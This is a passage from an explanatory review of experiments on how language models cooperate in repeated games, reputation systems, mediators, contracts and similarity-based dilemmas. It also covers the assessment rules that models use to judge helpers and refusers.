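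The researchers asked each model what it would do in the first round, and then what it would do after each of the four possible outcomes of a previous round, instead of having it play whole games. Whole games would have shown its choices only in the situations that happened to arise. The five answers define a complete strategy for a player that remembers one round, so the researchers could calculate how that strategy would fare against any opponent.

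They asked each question 50 times and counted the cooperative answers:

| Model | First round | Both cooperated | Partner exploited the model | Model exploited its partner | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 |

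The settings made most of the models answer almost deterministically, so the 50 answers are closer to one observation than to 50.

When playing copies of themselves, all five would nearly always keep cooperating once they had started. They differ in what happens after a mistake. GPT-4o's answers match grim trigger, so two copies would defect for good after one accidental defection. Claude's strategy, called Forgiver in the literature, cooperates unless its partner has just exploited it, but two copies would not recover from a mistake either. The victim would defect in the next round while the offender cooperated, and they would then swap roles every round, as two tit-for-tat players would. Each would average 2.5 points per round instead of 3.

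GPT-5 would escape it if the offender defected again while the victim retaliated, because GPT-5 always cooperated after mutual defection. After exploiting its partner, GPT-5 defected again in 23 of 50 answers.

Pal and colleagues also showed the models two past rounds. Claude then defected after a round of mutual cooperation if its partner had exploited it in the round before that. The extra history made Claude less forgiving, so its "Forgiver" strategy depended partly on being shown only the last round.

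Adding one sentence to the prompt could completely change a model's strategy. With "Maximize your own number of points" added, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o never cooperated in the first round, while GPT-5 and Llama still always did. The sentence added no new information, since the original prompt already defined the models' reward as the total number of points they collected. It also wasn't a good reason to defect, because cooperating with a reciprocating partner earns more over several rounds. The three models seem to have taken it as a hint about the behaviour the user wanted. Adding "Be a saint" instead made every model except Llama cooperate in all five situations.

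Differences in set-up probably also explain the contrast with Affonso's Llama results. He pooled ten games, sampled more varied answers and let the models write before choosing. Either way, a cooperation rate depends on both the model and the prompt, so we can't assume it will hold in another experiment.

### Reputation, moves and faces

Affonso's study gave its models no information about a partner except its moves. De Melo and colleagues also gave the partner a reputation and a face. They presented the prisoner's dilemma as a choice between investing in "project green", which meant cooperating, and "project blue". The payoffs were 7, 5, 3 and 2, and each game lasted 20 rounds.

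Before play, the researchers told each model that a questionnaire had rated its partner as cooperative or competitive, or that nothing was known about the partner. The partner was a script that played either generously or extortionately. After each round, the model received an uncaptioned picture of the partner's face. Some partners looked happy after mutual cooperation and regretful after exploiting the model. Others looked happy after exploiting it and regretful after mutual cooperation, as if they had missed an opportunity. The rest stayed neutral. The researchers ran every combination of reputation, strategy and face 39 times for each older model and ten times for each newer one.

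The partner's moves had the largest effect in both generations, but reputation also mattered. The older models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) cooperated 58.5 per cent of the time with partners of good reputation and 33.4 per cent with partners of bad reputation. For the newer reasoning models (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) the figures were 61.9 and 41.5 per cent.

The partner's facial expression affected the two generations differently. The older models cooperated 54.6 per cent of the time when the partner's expressions were cooperative and 43.6 per cent when the expressions were competitive. The newer models showed no overall effect, although Gemini 3 showed a small one. Their predictions of the partner's next move still changed with the face, so they had registered the expressions. De Melo and colleagues suggest that the newer models rely on faces only when stronger evidence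 is missing or contradictory.

The older models' sensitivity to all these signals could reflect social intelligence or a habit of matching the partner's apparent mood. The harmony game helps distinguish the two because cooperation is always the better choice. Cooperating earns 8 points if the partner cooperates and 7 if it defects, while defecting earns 7 and 3 respectively, so reputation, past moves and faces are irrelevant. A model that still answers defection with defection is following a habit that doesn't fit the payoffs.

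The older models did this often, which explains their cooperation rate of only about 60 per cent. Claude 3.5 once wrote that defecting would guarantee it at least 7 points, although mutual defection was worth only 3. The newer models defected often enough in the prisoner's dilemma to show that they could tell the two games apart, so their perfect score in the other game did not come from always choosing green without understanding it.

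The two generations also differ in their training, so reasoning may not be what made the difference. With the newer models' thinking effort at the minimum, the researchers found a single defection in 54 games. Claude 4.6 defected in one round to put pressure on a partner that had defected four times running. De Melo and colleagues also tested six open models, including thinking versions of Kimi-VL and Qwen 3.5, and none of them cooperated fully in the harmony game. So a reasoning stage is not enough by itself. (These models are smaller than the leading commercial ones, and some may have had trouble reading the pictures.)

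### The last round

Nobody can retaliate after a known last round, so it is a useful place to look for a motive. Affonso found three patterns, which show up clearly in the percentage of games in which each model cooperated in a given round:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
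| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 30.4 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Three of the four large Claude models cooperated about as often as before. Their cooperation rates are well below 100 per cent because many of the scripts had been defecting against them. Affonso suggests that these models treat cooperation as a "terminal value", something worth doing for its own sake, and he notes that their explanations mention fairness and mutual benefit even in round ten. But a tit-for-tat program would produce the same pattern without valuing anything, and he accepts that the models may simply not be inclined to apply backward induction to these decisions.

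De Melo and colleagues found that Claude 4.6 always cooperated with generous partners in the last round but generally defected against extortionate ones. This rules out simple kindness to everyone, but it could reflect either a concern to treat partners as they deserve or a fixed habit of reciprocating. The older Claude 3.5 also cooperated in all 351 final rounds with a generous partner, so this behaviour did not begin with the reasoning models. Among people who played the same game, 171 of 329 cooperated with a generous partner in the final round.

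Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1 cooperated until the end approached and then almost always defected. They seem to have cooperated for the sake of later rewards. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the best reply to a tit-for-tat partner is to defect only in the last round. Over ten rounds, this earns 32 points, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout or for defecting from round nine. Players using backward induction would defect from the start. Affonso connects the pattern to the equilibria of Kreps and colleagues, in which players defect only near the end.

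GPT-5.2 seems to defect in the last round for some reason other than expecting its partner to defect. It never cooperated in its 90 final rounds with generous partners, even though its expectation that the partner would cooperate averaged 0.88, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the reputation and the face were both favourable. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, cooperated in 252 of 351 such rounds.

In de Melo and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3 cooperated in 55 of 90 final rounds with generous partners, although Affonso describes the Gemini 3 family as always defecting in round ten. It cooperated in 26 of 30 games when the partner's reputation was good and in 9 of 30 when it was bad. When the reputation was unknown, it cooperated in 18 of 20 games with partners that had neutral or cooperative faces, but in only 2 of 10 with competitive ones. A cover story and some information about the partner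 were apparently enough to restore final-round cooperation, even though it earned the model nothing.

GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated in any round. Constant defection is the textbook strategy for a game with a known end, and the model's explanations use words such as "optimal" and "equilibrium" more often than Claude's do. Its moves alone do not show whether it reasoned backwards from round ten or treated every round as a separate game. It did badly with partners who would have reciprocated cooperation, since constant defection earns only 14 points against tit-for-tat.

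The full-sized GPT-5 behaved quite differently under neutral wording. Pal and colleagues had their five models play each other for exactly ten rounds. Every model cooperated in every round, except that GPT-5 defected in the tenth round of all its games. When the prompt specified "at least" ten rounds instead, GPT-5 also cooperated in every round.

### The chance that play ends

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperation can again be sustained only if the continuation probability is at least 1/2. Pal and colleagues told their models that each round had a 1, 10, 20 or 50 per cent chance of being the last, so cooperation was sustainable in every version, though only just at 50 per cent.

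Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers changed the most, with first-round cooperation falling from 49 out of 50 to 45, 30 and 10 as the game became shorter. GPT-5 kept cooperating at the start but became less likely to cooperate after exploiting its partner, doing so 43 times out of 50 when the chance of ending was 1 per cent and 9 times when it was 50 per cent. Claude's answers did not change. Llama switched to a strategy very close to grim trigger once the prompt mentioned even a 1 per cent chance that the game would end, and higher chances made almost no further difference.

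Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered models in tournaments against ten scripted strategies. They told the models to maximise their total score and set the chance of ending after each round at 10, 25 or 75 per cent. At 75 per cent, which is beyond the threshold, a self-interested player should defect.

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash, % cooperating | GPT-4o-mini, % cooperating |
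|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2 | 87.6 |
| 25% | 76.8 | 87.1 |
| 75% | 2.2 | 95.7 |

Gemini changed its behaviour where the theory predicts it should. GPT-4o-mini failed to adapt, and appears to have become more cooperative just when cooperation stopped being advantageous, but the shorter games could explain this. When each round has a 75 per cent chance of being the last, the average game lasts only 1.3 rounds, so most moves are opening moves, and GPT-4o-mini usually opened by cooperating. In longer games it had time to retaliate against defectors, so its higher cooperation rate in short games doesn't necessarily mean it had become more inclined to cooperate.

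The models explained every move, and Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other language models classify a tenth of the explanations. In the 75 per cent tournament, 146 of 148 classified explanations from Gemini mentioned how long the game might last, compared with three of ten from GPT-4o-mini. In one explanation, GPT-4o-mini noted the 75 per cent chance of ending but still recommended cooperation because it "could foster trust". Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the reasoning drove the decisions. The results are consistent with that conclusion, but these explanations may be rationalisations too.

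Each tournament ran only once, and the mix of opponents changed because successful strategies gained members after each phase. In the 75 per cent tournament, GPT-4o-mini had been eliminated by the third phase, after only 194 decisions.

A model's opponents seem to affect how forgiving it is as much as the length of the game does. When the chance of ending was 10 per cent, GPT-4o-mini cooperated 15.5 per cent of the time after a partner had exploited it, and Gemini did so 3.4 per cent of the time. In another tournament with the same chance of ending, where most opponents were other language models, these rates rose to 47.3 and 9.1 per cent. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving model in that tournament, at 62.6 per cent. In Affonso's games, its successor Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated after only 5.1 per cent of its partners' defections, although those games had an announced end and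 a different mix of opponents.

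## Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts compared

Meeting the same partner again is one of several arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* gives everyday examples of others, such as buyers checking a seller's ratings before ordering, or housemates agreeing that anyone who leaves a mess will pay for a cleaner. In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues compared four such arrangements, which they call mechanisms, using the same games and language models for each.

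### Four games and six models

The benchmark includes the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, and a public goods game in which three players each decide whether to put one point into a pot that grows by half. In its trust game, the investor and the trustee choose at the same time, and each gets 10 points if both cooperate and 4 if both defect.

In the remaining game, the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that amount. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns that price minus 2. Both would like to sell at 5, but a seller who undercuts to 4 earns 6. Once nobody names 5, a price of 3 is better than 4, and the same reasoning leads both sellers to name 2.

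The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points and had the models play in every combination, three times each, producing more than 50,000 decisions.

In a single round with no mechanism, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it free rode in about 80 per cent of cases. (A model that defects in a single round may still cooperate in a longer game.)

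### The mechanisms in the prisoner's dilemma

With repetition, the same players met again with a continuation probability of 0.8 and saw what everyone had done in the last three rounds.

With reputation, each player met a randomly chosen partner in every round. In the basic version, it saw its partner's last three rounds. In the extended version, it also saw how that partner's earlier partners had acted, and how their own partners had acted. This information can matter because a defection may be a punishment. If Ann defected against Bob, a stranger needs to know whether Bob had exploited somebody first to judge her fairly.

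A mediator is a third party that plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone knows in advance. Suppose the mediator cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. Delegating then becomes a third option in the prisoner's dilemma, and a player's own payoffs are:

| Player's choice | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
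| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better when the other player delegates too.

A contract attaches a payment to each action. Suppose both players sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other 2 points. A player who cooperates now gets 2 whatever the other does, because the payment makes up for being exploited, while a player who defects gets 1 either way. The contract therefore makes cooperation the better choice without adding any points to the total.

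The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each player proposed one, then voted for as many proposals as it liked. The proposal with the most votes won, but a contract took effect only if every player then signed it.

### Why all four can work in theory

Some games have an equilibrium, such as mutual defection, that every player likes less than another outcome, such as mutual cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues proved that in any such game, a mediator or a contract lets selfish players obtain the payoffs of the better outcome in a subgame perfect equilibrium. Repetition and extended reputation also allow this if the continuation probability is high enough.

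The proof adapts grim trigger to each mechanism. Players follow the cooperative plan as long as everyone else has, and return to the original equilibrium after any departure. The threat is credible because no player gains by being the only one to leave an equilibrium. With a mediator, for example, players delegate only to the one described above and defect if any other mediator wins the vote. A player who refuses to delegate gets 1 instead of 2, and gains nothing by backing a mediator that the others won't use. The argument for contracts is similar, with payments large enough to make cooperation the best action once everyone has signed.

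Reputation needs a rule about standing, under which everyone starts in good standing and loses it only by defecting against a partner in good standing. Players cooperate with partners in good standing and defect against the rest, and they lose nothing by punishing. They need the extended record to apply this rule. With the basic record, only a weaker form of the theorem holds, in which the threat of punishment deters defection but players might not want to carry it out.

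The experiments also showed the models only three past rounds, so the weaker form applies to every version of repetition and reputation they played. Cooperation is still worthwhile in the prisoner's dilemma. A defector gains 1 point immediately but loses 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 points over the next three rounds, with each round weighted by its chance of being played.

As with ordinary repetition, universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism.

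### How much the models gained

To compare the games, Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the payoffs so that universal defection scores 0 and universal cooperation scores 100 per cent. Applying the same scale to their average payoffs in each game gives these results:

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma, % | Public goods, % | Traveler's dilemma, % | Trust game, % | Average, % | After selection, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
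| None | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 | 99 |
| Basic reputation | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 | not run |
| Extended reputation | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 | not run |
| Mediator | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 70 | 100 |
| Contract | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 | 100 |

Contracts did best on average, but repetition beat them in the trust game. Contracts had their largest advantage in the public goods game, where they can charge a free rider without hurting the player who contributes.

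Contracts could also divide the gains very unevenly. In the public goods game, Qwen averaged 1.78 points under contracts, more than the 1.5 it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected. Claude's result varied widely between repetitions, so the size of its loss is uncertain, but Tewolde and colleagues note that Claude was sometimes so generous that it hurt its own score.

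In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80 to 89 per cent of the proposed mediators made delegation by everyone an equilibrium. However, GPT-4o and Qwen did not delegate consistently. GPT-4o sometimes identified one action as best and still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". This inconsistency largely explains why mediators did worse than contracts in the mixed population.

Mediators and contracts also need more outside support than repetition does. Someone must faithfully carry out the mediator's plan and collect the contract payments, and in these experiments a program did both. Tewolde adds that the ranking applies to these particular implementations. The voting procedure may explain some of the success of mediators and contracts, while players in the reputation games had no way to agree on how to judge one another.

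### Selection among the models

If users keep switching to the models that earn the most, the population will change. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a model of selection in which types that earn more than the average grow as a share of the population. They started with equal shares of the six models and updated them 1,000 times. At each step,

new share = old share × e^(0.1 × payoff) ÷ (the sum of these products for all models).

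The models themselves do not learn anything in this simulation. Their payoffs against each other stay fixed, and only their shares change.

In the prisoner's dilemma without a mechanism, a constant defector always earns 1 point more than a constant cooperator facing the same population. The ratio of defectors to cooperators therefore grows by a factor of e^0.1, or about 1.105, at every step. If they start in equal numbers, defectors outnumber cooperators by 148 to 1 after 50 steps. The defectors then have few cooperators left to exploit, and their payoff falls towards 1. In the experiment, selection eliminated GPT-4o, the only model that cooperated regularly, and the average gain fell from 7 to 2 per cent.

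A good mediator reverses this. Players who delegate earn 2 against each other and 1 against defectors, while defectors earn 1 against everyone. The delegators' share of the population therefore grows even if they start as a small minority.

Repetition is less certain to have this effect. At a continuation probability of 0.8, two tit-for-tat players average 2 points a round and two constant defectors average 1. When a tit-for-tat player meets a defector, it averages 0.8 and the defector averages 1.4. If x is the tit-for-tat players' share of the population, they average 0.8x − 0.2 points a round more than the defectors, so they spread only if they start as more than a quarter of the population. The models that Tewolde and colleagues tested included plenty of reciprocators, and selection raised the gain from repetition from 59 to 99 per cent.

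So the improvement under selection depends partly on the starting models. The simulation also never added a new model built to exploit the survivors. In one example with contracts, Qwen earned the second-highest payoff in the original population but the second-lowest by the end. Success in a mixed population can therefore depend on partners that selection later removes.

### Two puzzles about reputation

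The same models that reciprocated with a regular partner did poorly when partners changed. Under the reputation mechanism, they cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet. This is nearly the opposite of indirect reciprocity. Their written reasoning mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions or strategies in 58 per cent of cases.

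Tewolde suggests that mechanisms differ in how easily an agent can use them to make a good decision. A contract shows the agent the changed incentives directly, while a reputation requires it to interpret a history. The additional information in the extended record may therefore have been a distraction, which would explain why agents recovered 23 per cent of the possible gain with it and 32 per cent with the basic record.

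But the evidence that extra information does harm is weak. Almost two-thirds of the difference between the two versions comes from the trust game. Tewolde and colleagues also tested both versions in the prisoner's dilemma with five combinations of memory length and continuation probability. The basic version did better in three, one by a negligible margin, and the extended version did better in two.

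Long histories can reduce cooperation in some models. In one game in *The Memory Curse*, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 per cent of the time when shown one past round and 25 per cent when shown 80. But it still cooperated 95 per cent of the time when shown three, so the number of rounds is probably not the whole problem in CoopEval. The extended record there does, however, branch into the histories of many other players and is much longer than three lines.

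Basic reputation recovered less of the possible gain in the prisoner's dilemma as the continuation probability rose, with 54 per cent at 0.7, 41 per cent at 0.8 and 32 per cent at 0.9. This is another puzzle, because a longer future should encourage cooperation. With extended reputation, the share fell from 47 to 36 per cent and then rose to 41 per cent. Repetition showed no clear trend.

The scoring method may explain part of this. Tewolde and colleagues ran a fixed number of rounds instead of ending each game at random, and they set each round's weight to the previous round's weight multiplied by the continuation probability. The first round makes up about 30 per cent of the score at 0.7 and only a little over 10 per cent at 0.9. Since the models cooperated most with partners who had no record, a lower continuation probability gives more weight to the most cooperative part of the game,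 and could raise the score even if the models behaved the same way.

### Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning

The two versions of Gemini 3 Flash allow a direct test of reasoning, because one reasoned at a medium setting and the other gave only its decision. Their average earnings, on the same scale as before, were:

| Mechanism | With reasoning, % | Without reasoning, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 13 |
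| Repetition | 63 | 65 |
| Basic reputation | 28 | 20 |
| Extended reputation | 15 | 9 |
| Mediator | 87 | 85 |
| Contract | 106 | 114 |

(A model can score above 100 per cent under contracts because the other players may pay it.)

These figures are earnings, not cooperation rates, but they don't suggest that reasoning made the model much better or worse with any mechanism. Reasoning seems to have helped with reputation, but the version without it earned more in four of the five prisoner's dilemma tests of extended reputation. Li and Shirado found a large difference between two older Gemini models, but Gemini 3 Flash defected in single rounds even without reasoning, so reasoning could not have reduced its cooperation much.

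### Cooperating with a similar player

Two copies of the same program may have a reason to cooperate even in a single round with no mediator or contract. If they are certain to make the same choice, the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and both prefer mutual cooperation.

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022) studied players who have only partial information about how alike they are. Each player submits a policy that chooses a move based on a number measuring how much the two policies differ. A player who switches to a more selfish policy changes that number, and the other player's policy can respond to the change. Cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium in the usual sense.

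Language models have no such link between their choice and the other player's information. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models that the other player's decision-making was a stated percentage similar to their own, and had them play a single prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0.

Suppose a model takes a similarity of s to mean that the other player makes the same choice with probability s and otherwise defects. Cooperating then earns 2s points on average. Defecting earns 1, because the other player defects either way, so cooperation is better when s is above 1/2. In a donation game with cost c and benefit b, the threshold is c/b, which is also the threshold for the continuation probability in a repeated game. In the repeated game, cooperating makes the partner's later help more likely, while with similarity it is evidence that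 the partner is helping now.

Philosophers disagree about whether that evidence should affect a player's choice. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome, so it favours cooperating with a sufficiently similar player. Causal decision theory considers only what an action causes, and since one player's choice has no effect on the other's, it recommends defecting even against an exact copy.

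The models were divided too. Six of the nine, including Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, never cooperated at 0 per cent similarity and always did at 100 per cent, reaching full cooperation between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Its stated reason was that players who reason alike will both see that defection is better and defect. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70 per cent when similarity was 80 per cent, and was zero at 100 per cent similarity. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout. Each figure comes from only ten answers.

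More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash follow the calculation more closely. At low effort, its cooperation rose gradually with similarity, while at high effort it rose sharply at about 50 per cent similarity. In this game, reasoning therefore reduced cooperation with dissimilar players and increased it with similar ones. The models usually explained their choices in terms of their own payoff and seldom mentioned the players' joint welfare. When Kundu and colleagues raised the benefit of cooperation so that the threshold fell to 20 or 10 per cent, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma began cooperating at much lower levels of similarity.

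The calculation predicted behaviour less well for three players. The threshold in the public goods game is also 50 per cent, but only Gemini cooperated at high rates above it. DeepSeek and Gemma never exceeded 42 per cent, and Claude did not cooperate at all.

Cooperation seems to depend on the expected match in choices rather than on a sense of kinship. Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven models and found that the models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched their own as with a copy of themselves.

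However, the models were poor at judging whether a similarity score was meaningful. Kundu and colleagues told them that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which reveal nothing about how a player decides. Gemini and Claude still cooperated more as the score rose. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated the score as noise, but when it reached 100 per cent, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25 per cent of the time and Gemma about 67 per cent. Wording also affected cooperation. When the prompt gave the same information as a percentage of difference instead of similarity, Claude always defected, and Gemma cooperated only at zero difference.

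Kundu and colleagues also calculated real similarity scores from the models' answers to existing tests. With scores based on moral dilemmas or personality questions, the models recovered about 72 per cent of the possible gain. With scores based on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of expert knowledge on which their answers often differed, they recovered only 2 per cent. This rose to 62 per cent when the models read each other's answers and explanations and judged the similarity themselves. The increase occurred because they rated one another as far more alike than their answers were.

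Similarity's 72 per cent comes from the prisoner's dilemma alone, where repetition, mediators and contracts all did better, with 77, 83 and 84 per cent. Kundu and colleagues rank similarity just above mediators and below contracts by comparing that figure with CoopEval averages across four games.

Similarity may affect cooperation even when nobody mentions it. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* reports that, among 276 pairs of models in eight games, those with more similar internal representations cooperated more. Agents might also learn about similarity from experience. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a theory of agents that predict their own actions as well as their surroundings. Such agents can use their own upcoming actions as evidence about others running similar algorithms. Kundu and colleagues describe a 2026 follow-up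 by Meulemans and colleagues in which language models infer similarity without receiving a score, using past play either with each other or against the same scripted opponents.

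## How language models judge those who help and those who refuse

Tewolde and colleagues ran reputation games in which the players had no shared rule for judging whether a refusal to help was selfish or deserved.

### Four assessment rules

Researchers usually study these rules in the donation game, with a cost c and a benefit b. If every reputation is either good or bad, an observer has four situations to judge. The four best-known rules agree about two of them:

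| | Recipient in good standing | Recipient in bad standing |
|---|---|---|
| Donor helps | Good under all four rules | Good under image scoring and simple standing, bad under stern judging and shunning |
| Donor refuses | Bad under all four rules | Good under simple standing and stern judging, bad under image scoring and shunning |

Under image scoring, a donor's reputation depends only on whether it helps. Under simple standing, a donor gets a bad reputation only by refusing to help someone in good standing. Under stern judging, a donor also gets a bad reputation for helping someone in bad standing. Shunning is the harshest, because a donor paired with a recipient in bad standing gets a bad reputation whether it helps or refuses.

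Image scoring may look like common sense, but it discourages the refusals that give reputation its value. Suppose donors help only recipients in good standing, and each player is equally likely to be donor or recipient in any round. On average, a player is a recipient once before its next turn as a donor replaces its reputation. A good reputation is therefore worth b, a result that Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) derive in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*. If observers assign the wrong reputation with probability μ, helping someone in good standing pays when

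(1 − 2μ)b > c.

With a benefit of 5, a cost of 1 and an error rate of 1 per cent, a donor who helps gives up 1 point and gains 4.9 in future help. Under image scoring, this is also true when the recipient has a bad reputation, so a selfish donor should help that recipient too. But once everybody does this, a bad reputation no longer reduces the help a player receives, and selfish donors have no reason to help anyone. If donors do keep refusing recipients with bad reputations, they get bad reputations themselves, and so do those who then refuse them. *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity* (Uchida and Sasaki, 2013) describes how bad reputations spread this way until nobody has a good one.

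In papers published in 2004 and 2006, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched all the rules that also take the donor's own reputation into account. They found eight, called the "leading eight", that support nearly full cooperation and resist invasion by other strategies. Under all eight, according to Glynatsi and colleagues, a good player who helps another good player stays good, and anyone who refuses a good recipient becomes bad. A good donor can refuse a bad recipient and stay good, and a bad donor can become good again by helping a good recipient. These principles fix five of the eight verdicts in each rule. Each of the other three can be good or bad, which gives 2³ = 8 rules.

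Simple standing and stern judging are the only two of the leading eight norms that ignore the donor's own reputation. Image scoring and shunning are not among the eight, because both penalise a good donor for refusing to help a bad recipient.

### The verdicts of 21 models

People increasingly ask language models for advice about other people, so the rule a model uses to judge them could affect who gets help. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) set out to identify the rules that 21 models use.

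Each prompt told the model that it knew two people and had earlier formed a good or bad opinion of one of them. The other person then helped or did not help that person, and the model had to give its opinion of the donor in one word, "good" or "bad". The researchers combined five wordings, 240 ordered pairs of names and nine descriptions of the circumstances (one of them blank) with the two standings and two actions. This produced 43,200 prompts, or 10,800 for each of the four situations. The share of "good" answers in each situation gives the model's rule:

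| Rule or model | Helps good, % | Refuses good, % | Helps bad, % | Refuses bad, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Image scoring* | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| *Simple standing* | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| *Stern judging* | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| *Shunning* | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 100 | 0 | 100 | 3.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100 | 0.4 | 95.6 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100 | 14.2 | 100 | 30.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | 2.5 | 83.8 | 68.4 |
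| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 14.5 | 99.6 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 19.7 | 99.7 | 68.5 |
| Grok 2 | 100 | 0 | 72.3 | 50.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 2.5 | 62.0 | 69.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 2.2 | 26.5 | 82.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 96.1 | 0 | 46.1 | 0.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 100 | 84.9 | 100 | 83.5 |

The models largely agreed about recipients in good standing. Nineteen of the 21 always approved of helping them, and when someone refused to help them, 15 approved in less than 6 per cent of cases. Llama 2 7B was the main exception, and rated almost everybody good.

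Most models approved of helping recipients in bad standing, but approval of refusing them ranged from under 1 per cent to over 80 per cent. Most of the models' rules therefore lie between image scoring and simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. Within most families, newer and larger models were closer to simple standing, although Google's Gemma models moved towards shunning.

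DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, took the recipient's standing into account more than the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3 did. R1 was less tolerant of refusing to help good recipients and much more tolerant of refusing to help bad ones. This comparison covers only one pair of models, which also differ in their training.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 often declined to judge anyone on so little information, particularly when the donor had not helped. Their percentages cover only the cases they did judge, which may not be typical. The prompts also never explained what the recipient had done to seem bad, which might reasonably affect how the donor is judged.

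### From verdicts to cooperation

Pires and colleagues then calculated what would happen if everyone in a population of 100 adopted a model's judgements. Each player always helps, never helps, or helps only those in good standing. Recipients gain five times what donors give up, donors who intend to help fail 1 per cent of the time, and observers make mistakes at the same rate.

In the calculation, each mix of the three strategies produces a set of reputations, which determine the average payoffs. Players then copy others who earn more, using the same kind of formula as in the Diner's Dilemma, and occasionally switch strategy at random. The cooperation index is the probability that a donor helps, averaged over all the mixes the population passes through over a long period.

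When everyone shares the same opinion of each player, the index is about 0.96 for stern judging, 0.75 for simple standing, 0.51 for image scoring and 0.24 for shunning. Stern judging probably does better than simple standing because it makes players who help everyone lose their good reputation when they help someone in bad standing. Under simple standing these players always look good, so they can become common, and players who never help can then exploit them.

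Earlier models produced a similar ranking. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* describes a broad consensus that stern judging supports the most cooperation, closely followed by simple standing, while shunning and image scoring generally keep cooperation below 50 per cent. In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) simulated 64 tribes whose rules changed as tribes won and lost conflicts, and stern judging emerged whichever kind of conflict they used. They attribute this to the rule being unambiguous, since it gives every encounter one good move and one bad move.

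Most of the language models' rules gave an index between 0.5 and 0.75, and Llama 3.3 70B's gave the highest. GPT-4o did worse than its closeness to simple standing would suggest, because it approved of almost a fifth of refusals to help good recipients. If nine recipients in ten are in good standing, GPT-4o would judge a player who never helps to be good about 25 per cent of the time, and Llama 3.3 70B would do so about 10 per cent of the time.

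### When observers disagree

These results depend on public reputations, which everyone shares. When reputations are private, each player keeps its own opinion of everyone else, and the rule that does best with public reputations becomes one of the worst. Cooperation then falls almost to zero under Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts but stays moderate under Claude 3.5 Haiku's, which are close to image scoring.

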